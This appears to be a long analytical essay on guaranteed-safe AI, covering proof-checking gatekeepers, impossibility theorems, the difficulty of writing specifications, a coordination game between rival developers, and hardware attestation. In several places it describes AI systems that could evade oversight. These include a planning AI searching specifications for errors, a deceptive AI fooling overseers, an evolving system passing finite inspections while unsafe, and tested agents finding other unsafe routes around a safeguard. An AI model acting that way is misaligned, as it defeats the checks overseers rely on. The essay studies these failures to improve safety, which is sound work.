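Nate Soares's main objection to designs of this kind is, in effect, that F is no higher than U, meaning that containment fails before an AI becomes useful enough. He addressed the objection to an imaginary Eric Drexler in a July 2022 post, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, and warned that the real Drexler might hold different views. The imaginary Drexler wants to divide AI into separate services, none of which pursues goals of its own in the world. Soares expected that either the services would lack "the heart of intelligence" and be too weak to matter, or one of them would contain so much general intelligence that its developers would face the whole alignment problem again.

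Soares's reasoning depends on the sharp left turn. Humans owe much of their ability to culture and textbooks, which evolution didn't select for directly. An AI could likewise gain abilities from sources other than the training meant to align it, and these gains would not improve its aims. A service that was safe when its developers tested it could then become dangerous even if its assigned role stayed the same.

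Drexler answers the worry that the services would be too weak by saying that, in the open agency model, "division of labor does not imply division of competence". The model only describes roles, and very capable systems could fill every one. But one of those systems could still have the wrong aims.

Dalrymple accepted that possibility. In his proposal, the AI with enough general intelligence to worry Soares would be the one that searched for plans, and formal specifications and model-checking would direct it towards the desired objective. He also readily conceded that the proposal would "route around the central problem" if that problem was to build a system humanity could defer to for ever, which he left for later.

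A reader thought this made the central problem sound too ambitious. The reader saw the difficulty as building a system that comes to understand a great deal that people don't, enough to achieve something impressive in the real world, without killing everyone. Dalrymple replied that his plan needed little new science. The modelling stage would mostly consolidate what scientists already knew, and superhuman ingenuity would go into engineering, where the verifier could check the result.

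This reply is convincing for the grid, because the physics of power lines is long established and an AI that finds better settings is doing engineering. The reply is much less convincing for a drug that works through a biological mechanism nobody understands. Somebody would have to add the mechanism to the world model before the verifier could approve the drug. If the AI that proposed the drug had also discovered the mechanism, it would be helping to write the standard for judging its own proposals.

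Even on the grid, the planning AI remains unaligned. A commenter on Dalrymple's plan noted that anything able to find the required policy "is putting adversarial pressure on your theorem". Soares is therefore right that dividing up the work doesn't remove the danger. The operator no longer has to get the AI's aims right, but needs a specification and a world model that hold up when an intelligent system searches them for errors.

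### What the impossibility results rule out

Some mathematical results appear to rule out guaranteed safety for any general AI, however easy alignment turns out to be. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that, under strict definitions, no AI system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at the same time. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume it is safe. It is generally intelligent only if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

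The proof resembles Alan Turing's argument that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose an AI called A checks whether programs always stop. Someone writes a program G that runs A to check G itself. G runs for ever if A's output is that G always stops, and stops at once if A gives any other output.

If A is safe, it can't answer that G always stops, because giving that answer would make it false. So if A is safe, G always stops. Anyone who assumes that A is safe can prove this in a few lines, but A can't give that answer, so it fails on a problem that people can solve. This simple version assumes that A always gives an answer and makes no random choices, but the full proof needs neither assumption.

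Panigrahy and Sharan derive similar results for planning and for finding a path through a network. They also consider an AI that always finishes and attaches probabilities to its answers, and relax the definition of safety to let those probabilities be off by as much as 0.25. Even then, there is a program that provably stops at least 99% of the time and on which the AI never gives an answer.

In the main theorem, people have an advantage over A because they assume that A is safe, not because they reason better. If developers add this assumption to A, they get a new system, and someone can write a new version of G that defeats it. The theorem therefore establishes a permanent but narrow blind spot. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that a safe, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

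Guaranteed-safe designs can accept this limit. They can include a generally intelligent AI because people trust only the verifier, which isn't generally intelligent. The combined system is meant to be safe and trusted, so by the theorem it must fail on some problems that people can solve. The grid's gatekeeper already rejects many safe settings for lack of a proof. Power lines don't consult the gatekeeper and then do the opposite of what it predicts, but a case closer to the theorem could arise if the AI proposed a replacement for the gatekeeper itself. People might then have to supply an assumption from outside, as the correctness proof for the Lean checker con-leche does by assuming that set theory is consistent.

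*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) reaches the stronger conclusion that only narrow AI can have a lasting certificate of safety. The argument starts from Rice's theorem. If some programs have a given property of what they compute and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that property. Considering only finite computers doesn't remove the difficulty, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a statement holds for all finite systems, however large. Exhaustive search can check one particular finite system, but this may take impossibly long. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no verifier can be sound (never approving an unsafe system), complete (approving every safe system) and fast.

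Guaranteed-safe designs give up completeness, because the gatekeeper rejects even a safe proposal if its proof is missing or too long to check. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Rice's theorem and recommends building AI to be verifiable from the outset. No algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary AI has a desired property, but engineers can begin with components that provably have it and combine them in ways that preserve it.

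Melo and colleagues also describe a filter that works on any model certain to finish its calculation. A judging program checks each output and replaces a bad one with a fixed output it is known to accept. This is close to a gatekeeper, and they identify the same main difficulty, writing the judging program. The guarantee fails if the model runs in an open-ended loop, as AI agents do, because it may never produce a final output to judge. They propose a counter that stops the system after a set number of steps.

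Their paper was published as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). Gumbau Mezquita objects that a certificate for one finite machine does not cover what the machine will turn itself into. The objection rests on Rice's theorem applied to change. If a rule of self-modification makes at least one safe program unsafe and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next modification will preserve its safety status.

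A system can have a lasting certificate while its behaviour is still changing, contrary to Gumbau Mezquita's inference that the behaviour must stop changing first. Suppose a program always gives 50 hertz when asked for the grid's target frequency. When asked for its version number, it gives a number that rises by one each time it rewrites itself. Its behaviour never stops changing, yet a short proof shows that it will always give the right frequency. The theorem can still apply, because the same rule of self-modification could make another program fail. But the theorem rules out only a single algorithm that can judge every program, so engineers can still choose a program they can judge.

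Another of Gumbau Mezquita's theorems concerns verifiers that check a finite number of a system's responses and approve the system if all of them are correct. For every such verifier, there is an evolving system that passes each inspection but is unsafe throughout, because it behaves well on the inspected responses and badly on the others. This is a good argument against relying on tests, but it doesn't apply to a proof checker, which can establish a fact about infinitely many cases without examining each one, as the certificate for the power line did.

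Gumbau Mezquita also argues that using one general AI to supervise another does not help, because the supervisor must be as capable as the AI it supervises and so needs its own certificate. This is a problem for some forms of scalable oversight. But a proof checker can be far simpler than the AI that wrote the proof, so the chain of supervisors can end with a program that people have verified.

The paper does identify a real problem. If a system starts running its new version before the verifier has finished checking it, nobody knows during that time whether it is safe. The system can avoid this by stopping after each modification until the verifier finishes, but then it is unavailable while it waits. A grid operator can usually avoid both the uncertainty and the wait, because the gatekeeper checks settings and not the AI that proposes them. The AI could rewrite itself every night without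 needing a new certificate, as long as it remained weak enough to contain. Only changes to the gatekeeper, the specification or the world model would have to wait for verification.

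## Whether the difficulty of specification cancels the gain

A gatekeeper lets the grid operator use an AI without aligning it, but only if people can write a specification and a world model that hold up when the AI searches them for errors. If writing them is as hard as aligning the AI, the operator still faces an equally hard unsolved problem.

### The objection that the problem has only moved

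In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argued that a design with a world model, a specification and a verifier leaves the safety problem unsolved, having "just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing tool Hypothesis, likes formal verification but thinks some of its advocates overstate what it can do for AI. He recommended direct threat modelling instead, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why each thing would or wouldn't happen.

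A threat model for the grid might include a cyberattack during a heatwave and an engineer who takes bribes. Such a model costs less to write than a formal one and can cover threats that nobody knows how to formalise. But engineers who forget spare capacity in a specification would probably forget it in a threat model too. A threat model also can't check the AI's 105,000 proposals each year. The operator seems to need both, so that engineers can use the threat model to decide what to put into the formal one.

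Ammann's reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and it isn't clear that guaranteed-safe AI needs more assumptions than other strategies, or more contentious ones. It does make its assumptions explicit, so outsiders can audit them. A commenter who works on the approach added that, with proofs about each component, the remaining errors can only come from differences between the model and the world or between the specification and what people meant. Auditors then know where to look, but the proofs don't make the model or the specification more accurate.

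Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that an AI meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by any other method. This argument is persuasive about guarantees but not about safety in general. An aligned AI might notice a fault that no engineer had modelled and act sensibly, whereas a gatekeeper can only apply what people have written down.

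Guaranteed-safe AI requires people to describe the world an AI acts in instead of understanding the AI itself, which is worthwhile if that is easier. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy for playing chess well, so the world can be easier to describe than the agent acting in it. An operator who has to understand power lines instead of a network with a trillion parameters has a much easier task. The benefit is less obvious if the operator has to understand a human body.

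### Two reasons alignment might be hard

Alignment might be hard because AIs fail to adopt goals that people can state clearly. For example, an AI trained to earn good ratings might try to take control of the rating system instead of doing what the raters want. An outside check is useful in this case because engineers can state that every line must stay below 100°C, and the gatekeeper enforces that limit whether or not the AI has adopted it as a goal.

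Alignment might also be hard because people can't state what they want. That difficulty would affect the gatekeeper's check too, and may affect it more than it affects training. A doctor can often recognise bad advice without being able to define it in advance, so developers can train an AI on the doctor's ratings, but a gatekeeper needs the definition. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the AI should optimise. Training on ratings, though, produces that statement automatically, however imperfectly, while a gatekeeper's specification has to be good enough for people to rely on it alone. However, the specification only has to list what must not happen in one task, not describe everything people value.

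Programming offers a way to compare stating a requirement with meeting it. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) asked AI agents to write a formal specification for each of 581 programming competition problems. It tested whether the specifications accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones, using cases that included inputs competitors had devised to break each other's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, and other frontier models on 51% to 58%. The agents often failed to specify problems for which they could write a correct program.

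Stating a requirement can therefore be harder for an AI than meeting it, even when the problem comes with a full description in English. Newer models will probably do better. But the scores fell as Agarwal and colleagues added more varied tests, so a specification that passes a few tests may still be wrong. Another AI, asked to review the specifications, missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught.

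Results on planning are worse. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of AI agents and identified specification as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, models got the meaning right in only 25% to 34% of their translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language.

### An illustration with invented numbers

The probabilities below are invented to show how the parts combine, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose behavioural methods (training and testing) have a 0.10 chance of making a dangerous AI safe. The check works only if the specification and the model are both adequate and the AI can find a proof, so its chance of working is the product of three probabilities. Each is the chance that one part succeeds, given that the parts above it in the table have succeeded.

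| | If people can state the requirement | If stating it is the hard part |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate specification | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Adequate world model | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Proof found | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The check works | 0.324 | 0.081 |
| The check or behavioural methods work, if independent | 0.392 | 0.173 |

If people can state the requirement, the check is more than three times as likely to work as behavioural methods. If stating it is the hard part, replacing behavioural methods with the check would slightly lower the chance of success, from 0.10 to 0.081. With these numbers, the two are equally likely to work when the chance of an adequate specification is about 0.19.

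The operator can use both. If the check is an independent second layer, both layers fail with probability 0.90 × 0.919, or about 0.827, so the chance that at least one works is about 0.17. With the first layer alone it is 0.10, so adding the check raises it by more than two-thirds, even if the check would be a poor replacement for that layer.

Independence matters a great deal here. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten protections that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, the chance is still 10%, and nine of the protections add nothing. For the two layers here,

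P(at least one works) = 0.10 + 0.90 × q,

where q is the chance that the check works when behavioural methods have failed. Independence makes q equal to 0.081. If q is half that, the total is about 0.14, and if the check works only when behavioural methods do, the total stays at 0.10. The best case is a check that works only when behavioural methods fail, which gives about 0.18.

The chance that guaranteed-safe AI works where behavioural methods have failed depends on why they failed. If they failed because nobody could say what good behaviour was, the specification is probably wrong too, and the chance is low. An AI that can fool its overseers may also be better than most at finding gaps in a specification. But if training failed because the AI was deceptive, and people can state the requirement, the approach may still work, because deception doesn't make a false proof valid.

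Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques and found that the cheap ones, such as training on human or AI feedback, fail in almost all the same ways. Bengio's Scientist AI had a different pattern of weaknesses, with high cost a central one. They did not assess a gatekeeper that checks proofs, and they call their analysis exploratory, but it supports the idea that a safeguard that fails differently from the others can be valuable even if it isn't very reliable.

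A second layer can also do harm by making people careless. Suppose the operator sees a proof and cuts back on testing and safety training. If this lowered the chance that behavioural methods work from 0.10 to below about 0.02, the combined chance of success would be less than 0.10, and the operator would have done better without the check.

### What a strict check costs in usefulness

The illustration leaves out the useful work that a check prevents. Dung and Mai note that a formal guarantee can fail to provide safety because the formal definition may be too narrow to exclude some catastrophes, or because the guaranteed system may perform so poorly that nobody uses it. Forbidding more to exclude those catastrophes tends to make the system perform worse.

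Dantas and colleagues describe an extreme case from a study of AI agents that handled customer transactions. A safeguard stopped 94% of the agents' unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents did the job properly and without a safety violation less than one time in 20, because they kept finding other unsafe ways to do it. This is a single study, and Dantas and colleagues say it needs independent replication. An AI trained to work with a gatekeeper might do much better. But the result shows why the share of unsafe actions blocked is a poor measure of a safeguard, since switching the agents off would block all of them and leave the job undone.

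The results based on Rice's theorem showed that some loss of useful work is unavoidable in theory. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that looks for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true. A gatekeeper that requires proof has to reject the program until somebody proves the conjecture.

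This loss is probably small in practice. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty comes mainly from programs designed to cause it. A gatekeeper also needs only a checkable list that contains everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, not a verdict on every program. For a power grid, that list could contain enough safe settings to maintain supply in all ordinary conditions.

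A larger loss comes from the limits on what a check can enforce. *Containment Verification* (2026) routes every outside action of an AI through a verified boundary but, like the seL4 kernel, can't guarantee that the AI's messages are truthful or free of manipulation. Much of what people want from a general-purpose AI, including advice, explanation and argument, is valuable because of its meaning.

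Hatfield-Dodds expects the same limit to affect plans to use AI only for producing verified software, because such software won't outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. People will therefore keep using machine learning for those tasks and will need another way to make it safe. Omohundro replied that a gatekeeper lets people keep using machine learning, since the AI can use any method to find a solution and a proof before submitting them. This is a good answer for tasks that people can specify, but most of the tasks left to machine learning are too hard to specify.

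### High Impact Tasks

A narrow system could still be very important if it did the right task. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* defines High Impact Tasks as powerful, transformative tasks that change the strategic situation and reduce the overall risk from AI. Its examples range from cyberdefence to building self-replicating nanotechnology and running much of the economy and the military. Many tasks can each reduce the danger a little, so no single task has to remove it. This favours guaranteed-safe designs, which suit collections of narrow systems.

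The article also raises a serious problem for them. It argues that people who expect alignment to be harder also tend to think more powerful tasks are necessary, because they worry more about unaligned AIs that others might deploy. Someone who expects alignment to be easy may be satisfied with automated cybersecurity, while a pessimist may think only something like nanotechnology would be enough. If the pessimist is right, an outside check is most needed when the required tasks are hardest to specify.

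This is a correlation between opinions, and the article accepts that it is inexact. Stephen McAleese had suggested rating a task's difficulty separately from the complexity of the feedback an AI needs. The article prefers a single scale, but McAleese's two separate ratings are more useful here, because whether people can specify a task depends mainly on the task, not on how deceptive the AI is.

Verified infrastructure is the most promising case. When engineers replace an old program, they can use it as most of the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of translating a program from C into Rust, with a proof that the new version does the same thing and lacks certain kinds of security flaw. Engineers still have to decide which of the old program's oddities were intentional. ARIA's programme has moved in this direction, and its targets include microelectronics as well as software,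 according to Ammann's profile at MATS, a research training programme.

Ammann argues that AI which finds bugs helps attackers as much as defenders, whereas verified software could let defenders stop competing with attackers altogether. That is too optimistic, because attackers can still bribe staff or exploit hardware that doesn't behave as the proof assumes. One commenter on Ammann's article called better software security welcome but "not really an AI safety agenda". Another answered that leading AI companies can't yet protect their models from theft by a determined state, and that a stolen model could ruin a plan to slow the race towards superintelligence. The second view is more convincing. Verified infrastructure would make AI takeover and theft harder, but it wouldn't stop an AI from persuading people or designing a pathogen.

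Success in automated alignment research could reduce the risk far more, since it might produce AIs that people can trust with tasks nobody can specify. Some of the work is easy to check. A proof checker can confirm a theorem, and Anthropic chose to have AI agents work on failures such as deception partly because public benchmarks could measure the agents' progress. But a benchmark score isn't a guarantee. To guarantee safety, a gatekeeper would need a formal statement of what it means for the resulting AI to be aligned, and writing that statement is a large part of the research problem.

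*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that alignment research involves many "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and which humans judge in systematically flawed ways. AI agents could therefore produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment without intending to deceive. Even correct results could lead to an overconfident conclusion if combined wrongly, and a gatekeeper that checked each result separately would not detect the error.

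Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* is more hopeful. It proposes automating the research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods, doing a huge amount of it, and using the results to help automate the more conceptual work. Guaranteed-safe methods could contribute to the formal part. They could also limit a research AI's access to computers and networks, but neither use would show that the AI's conclusions about alignment were right.

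In drug design, the specification can be short, such as "no more than one patient in 10,000 suffers liver failure". The difficulty is in the world model, which has to cover how a new molecule affects human bodies. Hatfield-Dodds said that proving DNA sequences safe for people would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Even if AI makes that progress much faster, people would still have to audit the resulting model before they could rely on a proof about it.

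Clinical trials can provide some of the safety evidence instead, because a molecule has the same effects whether or not anyone is observing it. By the earlier formula for clean records, about 30,000 patients without a case of liver failure would support the limit of one in 10,000. However, a hostile AI might still design a drug whose harm appears only after the trial has ended.

One of the article's High Impact Tasks is to make transmissible vaccines against biological weapons. Trials are much less reassuring for these vaccines than for drugs, which doctors can stop prescribing, because nobody can recall a vaccine that spreads from person to person. The case for requiring a proof is therefore strongest for these vaccines, although the biological model is also least likely to support one.

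### When the gain survives

Hatfield-Dodds's objection holds for only some tasks. The operator keeps most of the gain when people agreed on what counted as failure, and knew how the equipment worked, before the AI arrived. Power lines and memory errors in software meet both conditions, and a deceptive AI doesn't make either harder to describe.

The gain is smaller when people can state or model only part of what matters. For example, a gatekeeper could stop a drug laboratory's machines from making anything outside an approved list, but doctors would still rely on trials to find out whether the approved drugs were safe. The gatekeeper's value then depends on whether it blocks failures that the other safeguards miss.

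The gain disappears when writing the specification is the job people wanted the AI to do. If they could formally define an aligned AI, a trustworthy political adviser or a good long-term future, they would already have solved much of the problem they needed help with. A gatekeeper could still limit how such an AI affects computers and machines, but people would have to judge its advice in some other way.

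## Whether the approach needs global coordination

A gatekeeper restrains only the AI behind it. Even if every proof about the operator's grid were correct, an AI that another company runs without safeguards could still break into the power stations or help someone make a pathogen. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a technical solution isn't enough unless people adopt it globally. The fifth premise, that organisations will use the method, therefore has to hold for nearly everyone who could build dangerous AI, or somebody has to stop those who refuse.

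The need for global coordination makes the bet look lopsided, because it combines pessimism about alignment with optimism that rival companies and governments will all use advanced AI only where its safety has been proved. If they could agree on that, they might also agree not to build it at all. The main reply is that safeguarded AI offers them some benefit in return for accepting limits.

### The original strategy

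Dalrymple wanted an agreement that selfish parties would accept. In his "Neorealist Success Model", part of *Threat Model*, he judges a strategy by whether it would leave a large enough coalition of decision-makers better off, by their own standards, than the alternatives would. He thought such a coalition could negotiate a move to safeguarded AI even if it was less competitive than unrestricted AI. Any strategy that failed this test seemed to him to need unrealistic political victories.

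Davidad's Open Agency Architecture included a bargaining procedure. One system would help the parties' representatives agree on what was open to negotiation. Another would calculate how much each party stood to gain from each possible policy, and choose one where no change could benefit one party without making another worse off. The parties would then compare that policy with what would happen without it and decide, perhaps by weighted vote, whether to deploy it. Davidad didn't settle how to weight the votes, and rival governments would probably disagree about that first.

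ARIA's first thesis proposed demonstrating the approach before negotiating limits on AI. Success on an electricity grid, for example, would help build a scientific consensus that people could restrict their use of frontier AI to systems with quantitative guarantees, and that such systems could eventually defend humanity against rogue AI. Governments and companies could then agree not to release superhuman AI agents without such limits until those defences were ready.

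The 2023 explanation of the plan called for a joint commitment from leading AI companies by 2028 at the latest and an international consortium by 2029. In a later review of the plan's progress, one of the explanation's two writers praised Dalrymple's coalition-building but found international coordination an even bigger bottleneck than expected, because politicians weren't seriously considering an AI equivalent of CERN, the European physics laboratory. The reviewer thought every other plan had this problem too, and that Dalrymple's would probably come too late. By May 2026, ARIA also considered timely consensus on gatekeepers less likely, according to Ammann's thesis.

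The 2023 explanation warned that any AI able to help build the world model would probably already be able to improve itself. If so, developers would need to coordinate before they had a safeguarded system to demonstrate.

### A game with two stable outcomes

In an appendix to the first thesis, Dalrymple modelled the decision as a game in which two players each choose safeguarded or mainstream AI. Winning the race with a mainstream AI that turns out to be aligned is worth 1, and an accident is worth 0. The other assumptions are:

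- Mainstream AI causes an accident 50% of the time and safeguarded AI 0.6% of the time.
- Safeguarded AI yields about 17% of the economic value of mainstream AI for ten years, after which the restriction ends. With future income discounted at 5.33% a year, this preserves about 66% of the total value.
- A player with safeguarded AI beats a mainstream rival only 5% of the time.
- Losing to an aligned mainstream AI is worth 0.1, but losing to a safeguarded one is almost as good as winning with one, because its owner would share the benefits.

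The table gives the expected payoff to one player.

| | Rival chooses safeguarded AI | Rival chooses mainstream AI |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safeguarded AI | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Player chooses mainstream AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

For example, a player who chooses mainstream AI against a safeguarded rival wins 95% of the time, but half of those wins end in an accident:

(0.95 × 0.5 × 1) + (0.05 × 0.65) ≈ 0.51.

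The best reply to a safeguarded rival is to use safeguarded AI too, and the best reply to a mainstream rival is mainstream AI. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither player can gain by switching alone. Both players prefer the safe one, but it is worth choosing only if the rival is likely enough to choose it as well. If q is the probability that the rival does, the player should choose safeguarded AI when

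0.66q + 0.08(1 − q) > 0.51q + 0.28(1 − q),

which means when q is above about 57%. With five independent rivals, any one of whom could spoil the outcome, each would have to be about 89% likely to comply.

In this model, pessimism about alignment makes political agreement possible, because each player holds back partly out of fear of its own AI. On Dalrymple's assumptions, if the chance of an accident with mainstream AI were below about 34%, each player would do better with mainstream AI whatever the rival did. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement would last only if someone enforced it. More patient players would hold back at lower risks. At a discount rate of 1%, which Dalrymple also considered, the cut-off falls to about 9%.

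The 50% figure was a deliberately noncommittal assumption, not an estimate from evidence. Dalrymple later put the remaining risk from AI at 5 to 8%, which measures something slightly different but is below both cut-offs. The model also assumes that the players agree about the risk. A government that believes its own developers have solved alignment has little reason to wait, however high its rival thinks the risk is.

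Delay can also remove the model's safe equilibrium. Dalrymple's strategy was to have defences in under 15 years and, in the meantime, to get more than 5% of unconstrained AI's value from safeguarded AI. At exactly 5%, the equilibrium disappears if the wait is longer than about 14 years.

### What rivals could check

Proofs could make each side more confident that the other is complying. Dalrymple and colleagues compare them with the inspections behind several nuclear treaties, which countries ratified largely because each could verify that the others weren't diverting nuclear activities to military use. A rival can check a proof on its own computer without trusting whoever supplied it. Test results are harder to share because, as *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* points out, an outsider who wants to rely on them may need to see commercially and strategically sensitive data.

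The comparison with nuclear arms control supports verification in general more than formal proof, since nuclear inspectors count and measure material without proving theorems about it. AI is also harder to track than uranium, because anyone with access to a trained model can copy it. But training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, which inspectors can count. Limits on training therefore resemble arms control more closely than limits on how people use a finished model do.

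Ammann suggests that a company could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a computing cluster had stayed below an agreed limit during training. Such a proof establishes that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose a colour-blind inspector has one red ball and one green ball, and someone wants to prove that the colours differ without revealing which is which. The inspector hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Someone who can see the difference always knows whether the inspector swapped them. A cheat has to guess, and would guess right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts.

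For training, the company could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its records, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered them. It could then use a zero-knowledge proof to show the rival that the total computing in those records was below the limit, without revealing anything about its methods. But the proof can't show that the records are complete or that the company has no second data centre, so inspectors would still need other evidence, such as chip sales and satellite images. According to Ammann's thesis, zero-knowledge proofs need further work before they can be used this way at the necessary scale.

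Both sides also have to accept the same specification and world model. Each can audit them, but the side with the more capable AI is more likely to find a gap and keep quiet about it.

### Whether the machine matches the proof

Suppose two countries have connected grids, so that a blackout in one can spread to the other. One country promises to keep its AI behind a verified gatekeeper and sends its neighbour the proof. The neighbour can check every step of the proof and still not know what is running in the control room. Andrew Dickson argues that there is no straightforward way to tell whether a machine is the one a proof describes. Its circuits may differ from the design, or contain a defect or a secret backdoor.

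Ammann's answer is to combine the proof with cryptographic authentication and secure hardware, such as flexHEG, a proposed mechanism for enforcing agreed rules on AI chips. Hardware attestation, the basic technique, works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into a chip and publishes a matching key that anyone can use to check its signatures.
2. When the computer starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads.
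3. The neighbour sends a new random number, so that the operator can't reuse an old reply.
4. The chip signs the fingerprint and the number with its secret key.
5. The neighbour checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program in the proof.

This identifies the software if the chip can be trusted, so Dickson's question now applies to the chip. The manufacturer may have kept a copy of the key, or the operator may have extracted it in a laboratory. Someone who discovered a weakness in the signature scheme could forge the reply. The chip also can't show that its computer is the one wired to the power stations, so somebody has to inspect the cables.

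Inspectors could also examine a random sample of chips. If someone had tampered with 1% of a company's chips, a sample of 300 would include at least one tampered chip about 95% of the time. This would help detect secret training runs, because hiding a large run would probably mean tampering with many chips. It would be much less useful for the grid, where the gatekeeper may run on a single chip.

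### What one country or company can do alone

A water company that installs the kind of verified firewall ARIA has in mind becomes safer even if no one else installs one, and the firewall matters more if other people release dangerous AI. Dalrymple and colleagues also list geofences, remote kill switches and verified sensors, which could be useful even if the more ambitious designs fail.

The benefits of verified infrastructure grow roughly in step with its use, so if 90% of power stations have a sound firewall, most of the grid is better protected. Gatekeepers for AI models need wider adoption, because even if 90% of AI companies install them, an attacker can use a model from one of the others. Similarly, a single DNA supplier that doesn't screen its orders may be enough for someone who wants to make a pathogen. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its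 behaviour, anyone with suitable computers can run it without a gatekeeper.

Infrastructure that is hard enough to attack could still reduce the need for an agreement. In Dalrymple's game, better defences might raise the 5% chance that a player with safeguarded AI prevails over a mainstream rival. If that chance rose above about 37%, safeguarded AI would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Nobody has shown that verified infrastructure could raise it that much.

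Lower costs would help too. Dalrymple and colleagues expect much of the cost of a specification and its verification tools to come at the start, so each new AI would be cheaper to check. Developers who rely on testing have to repeat a thorough set of tests for every system. The saving is plausible for a power grid, because power lines obey the same physics whichever AI proposes the settings.

### The politics of late 2026

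In September 2026 six American companies signed an accord with President Trump on "Super Intelligence", his administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president presented it as a way to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

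Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed that by 31 December each would form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

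A company could include verified containment in its technical controls, but it could also meet every commitment with tests and ordinary audits, without any formal guarantee. Such audits might give the six companies some confidence in one another, but a voluntary pledge with no date for results is weak grounds for the 89% confidence they would need in the game.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes binding rules, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days,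 which suggests that one company achieves little by holding back alone.

The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, but his proposals met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. US legislation had largely stalled by then, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that to change when Democrats take control of Congress in January, though the White House may resist.

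Amodei's rules wouldn't need formal guarantees either, because a government can send inspectors into companies on its own territory and punish those that lie. Proofs and attested records of what a company's computers did could help with the waiting period, by showing whether the company used a particular model to build its successor. They would help much less in deciding whether a training run is too risky to allow, because nobody knows how to specify that. They would be most useful between rival states that refuse to admit each other's inspectors, but neither the accord nor a US law on AI companies would bind a developer working in China.

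## What the research is worth if alignment is easy or moderately hard

If alignment turns out to be easy, and the AI that runs the grid sincerely wants to keep the power on, the operator no longer needs a gatekeeper to stop it from deliberately sabotaging the grid. But the AI can still make a dangerous mistake, and someone else's equally obedient AI may be helping a hacker break into a power station.

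Developers can train their models to refuse such requests, but they can't control every copy. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI was lowering barriers for attackers. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean that nobody can restrict AI's offensive abilities to well-meaning users anymore.

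Aligned AI also produces more work than people can review. Ammann's thesis for ARIA cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics program by itself, a job that would have taken engineers two to 17 weeks. Someone who reads 200 lines an hour would need two working weeks just to read the result.

### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has already shifted its funding towards these problems. It had planned to give £18 million to one non-profit to develop the machine-learning abilities a gatekeeper would need. According to ARIA's funding page, the first phase gave up to five teams three and a half months to write full proposals.

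In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple told colleagues that he would more likely than not choose none of them, because frontier models were improving so fast that he no longer saw much need for the work. In ARIA's interview about the decision, he recalls that he hadn't considered stopping so late until the agency's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" ARIA cancelled the award and later moved the £18 million into tools for modelling and proof.

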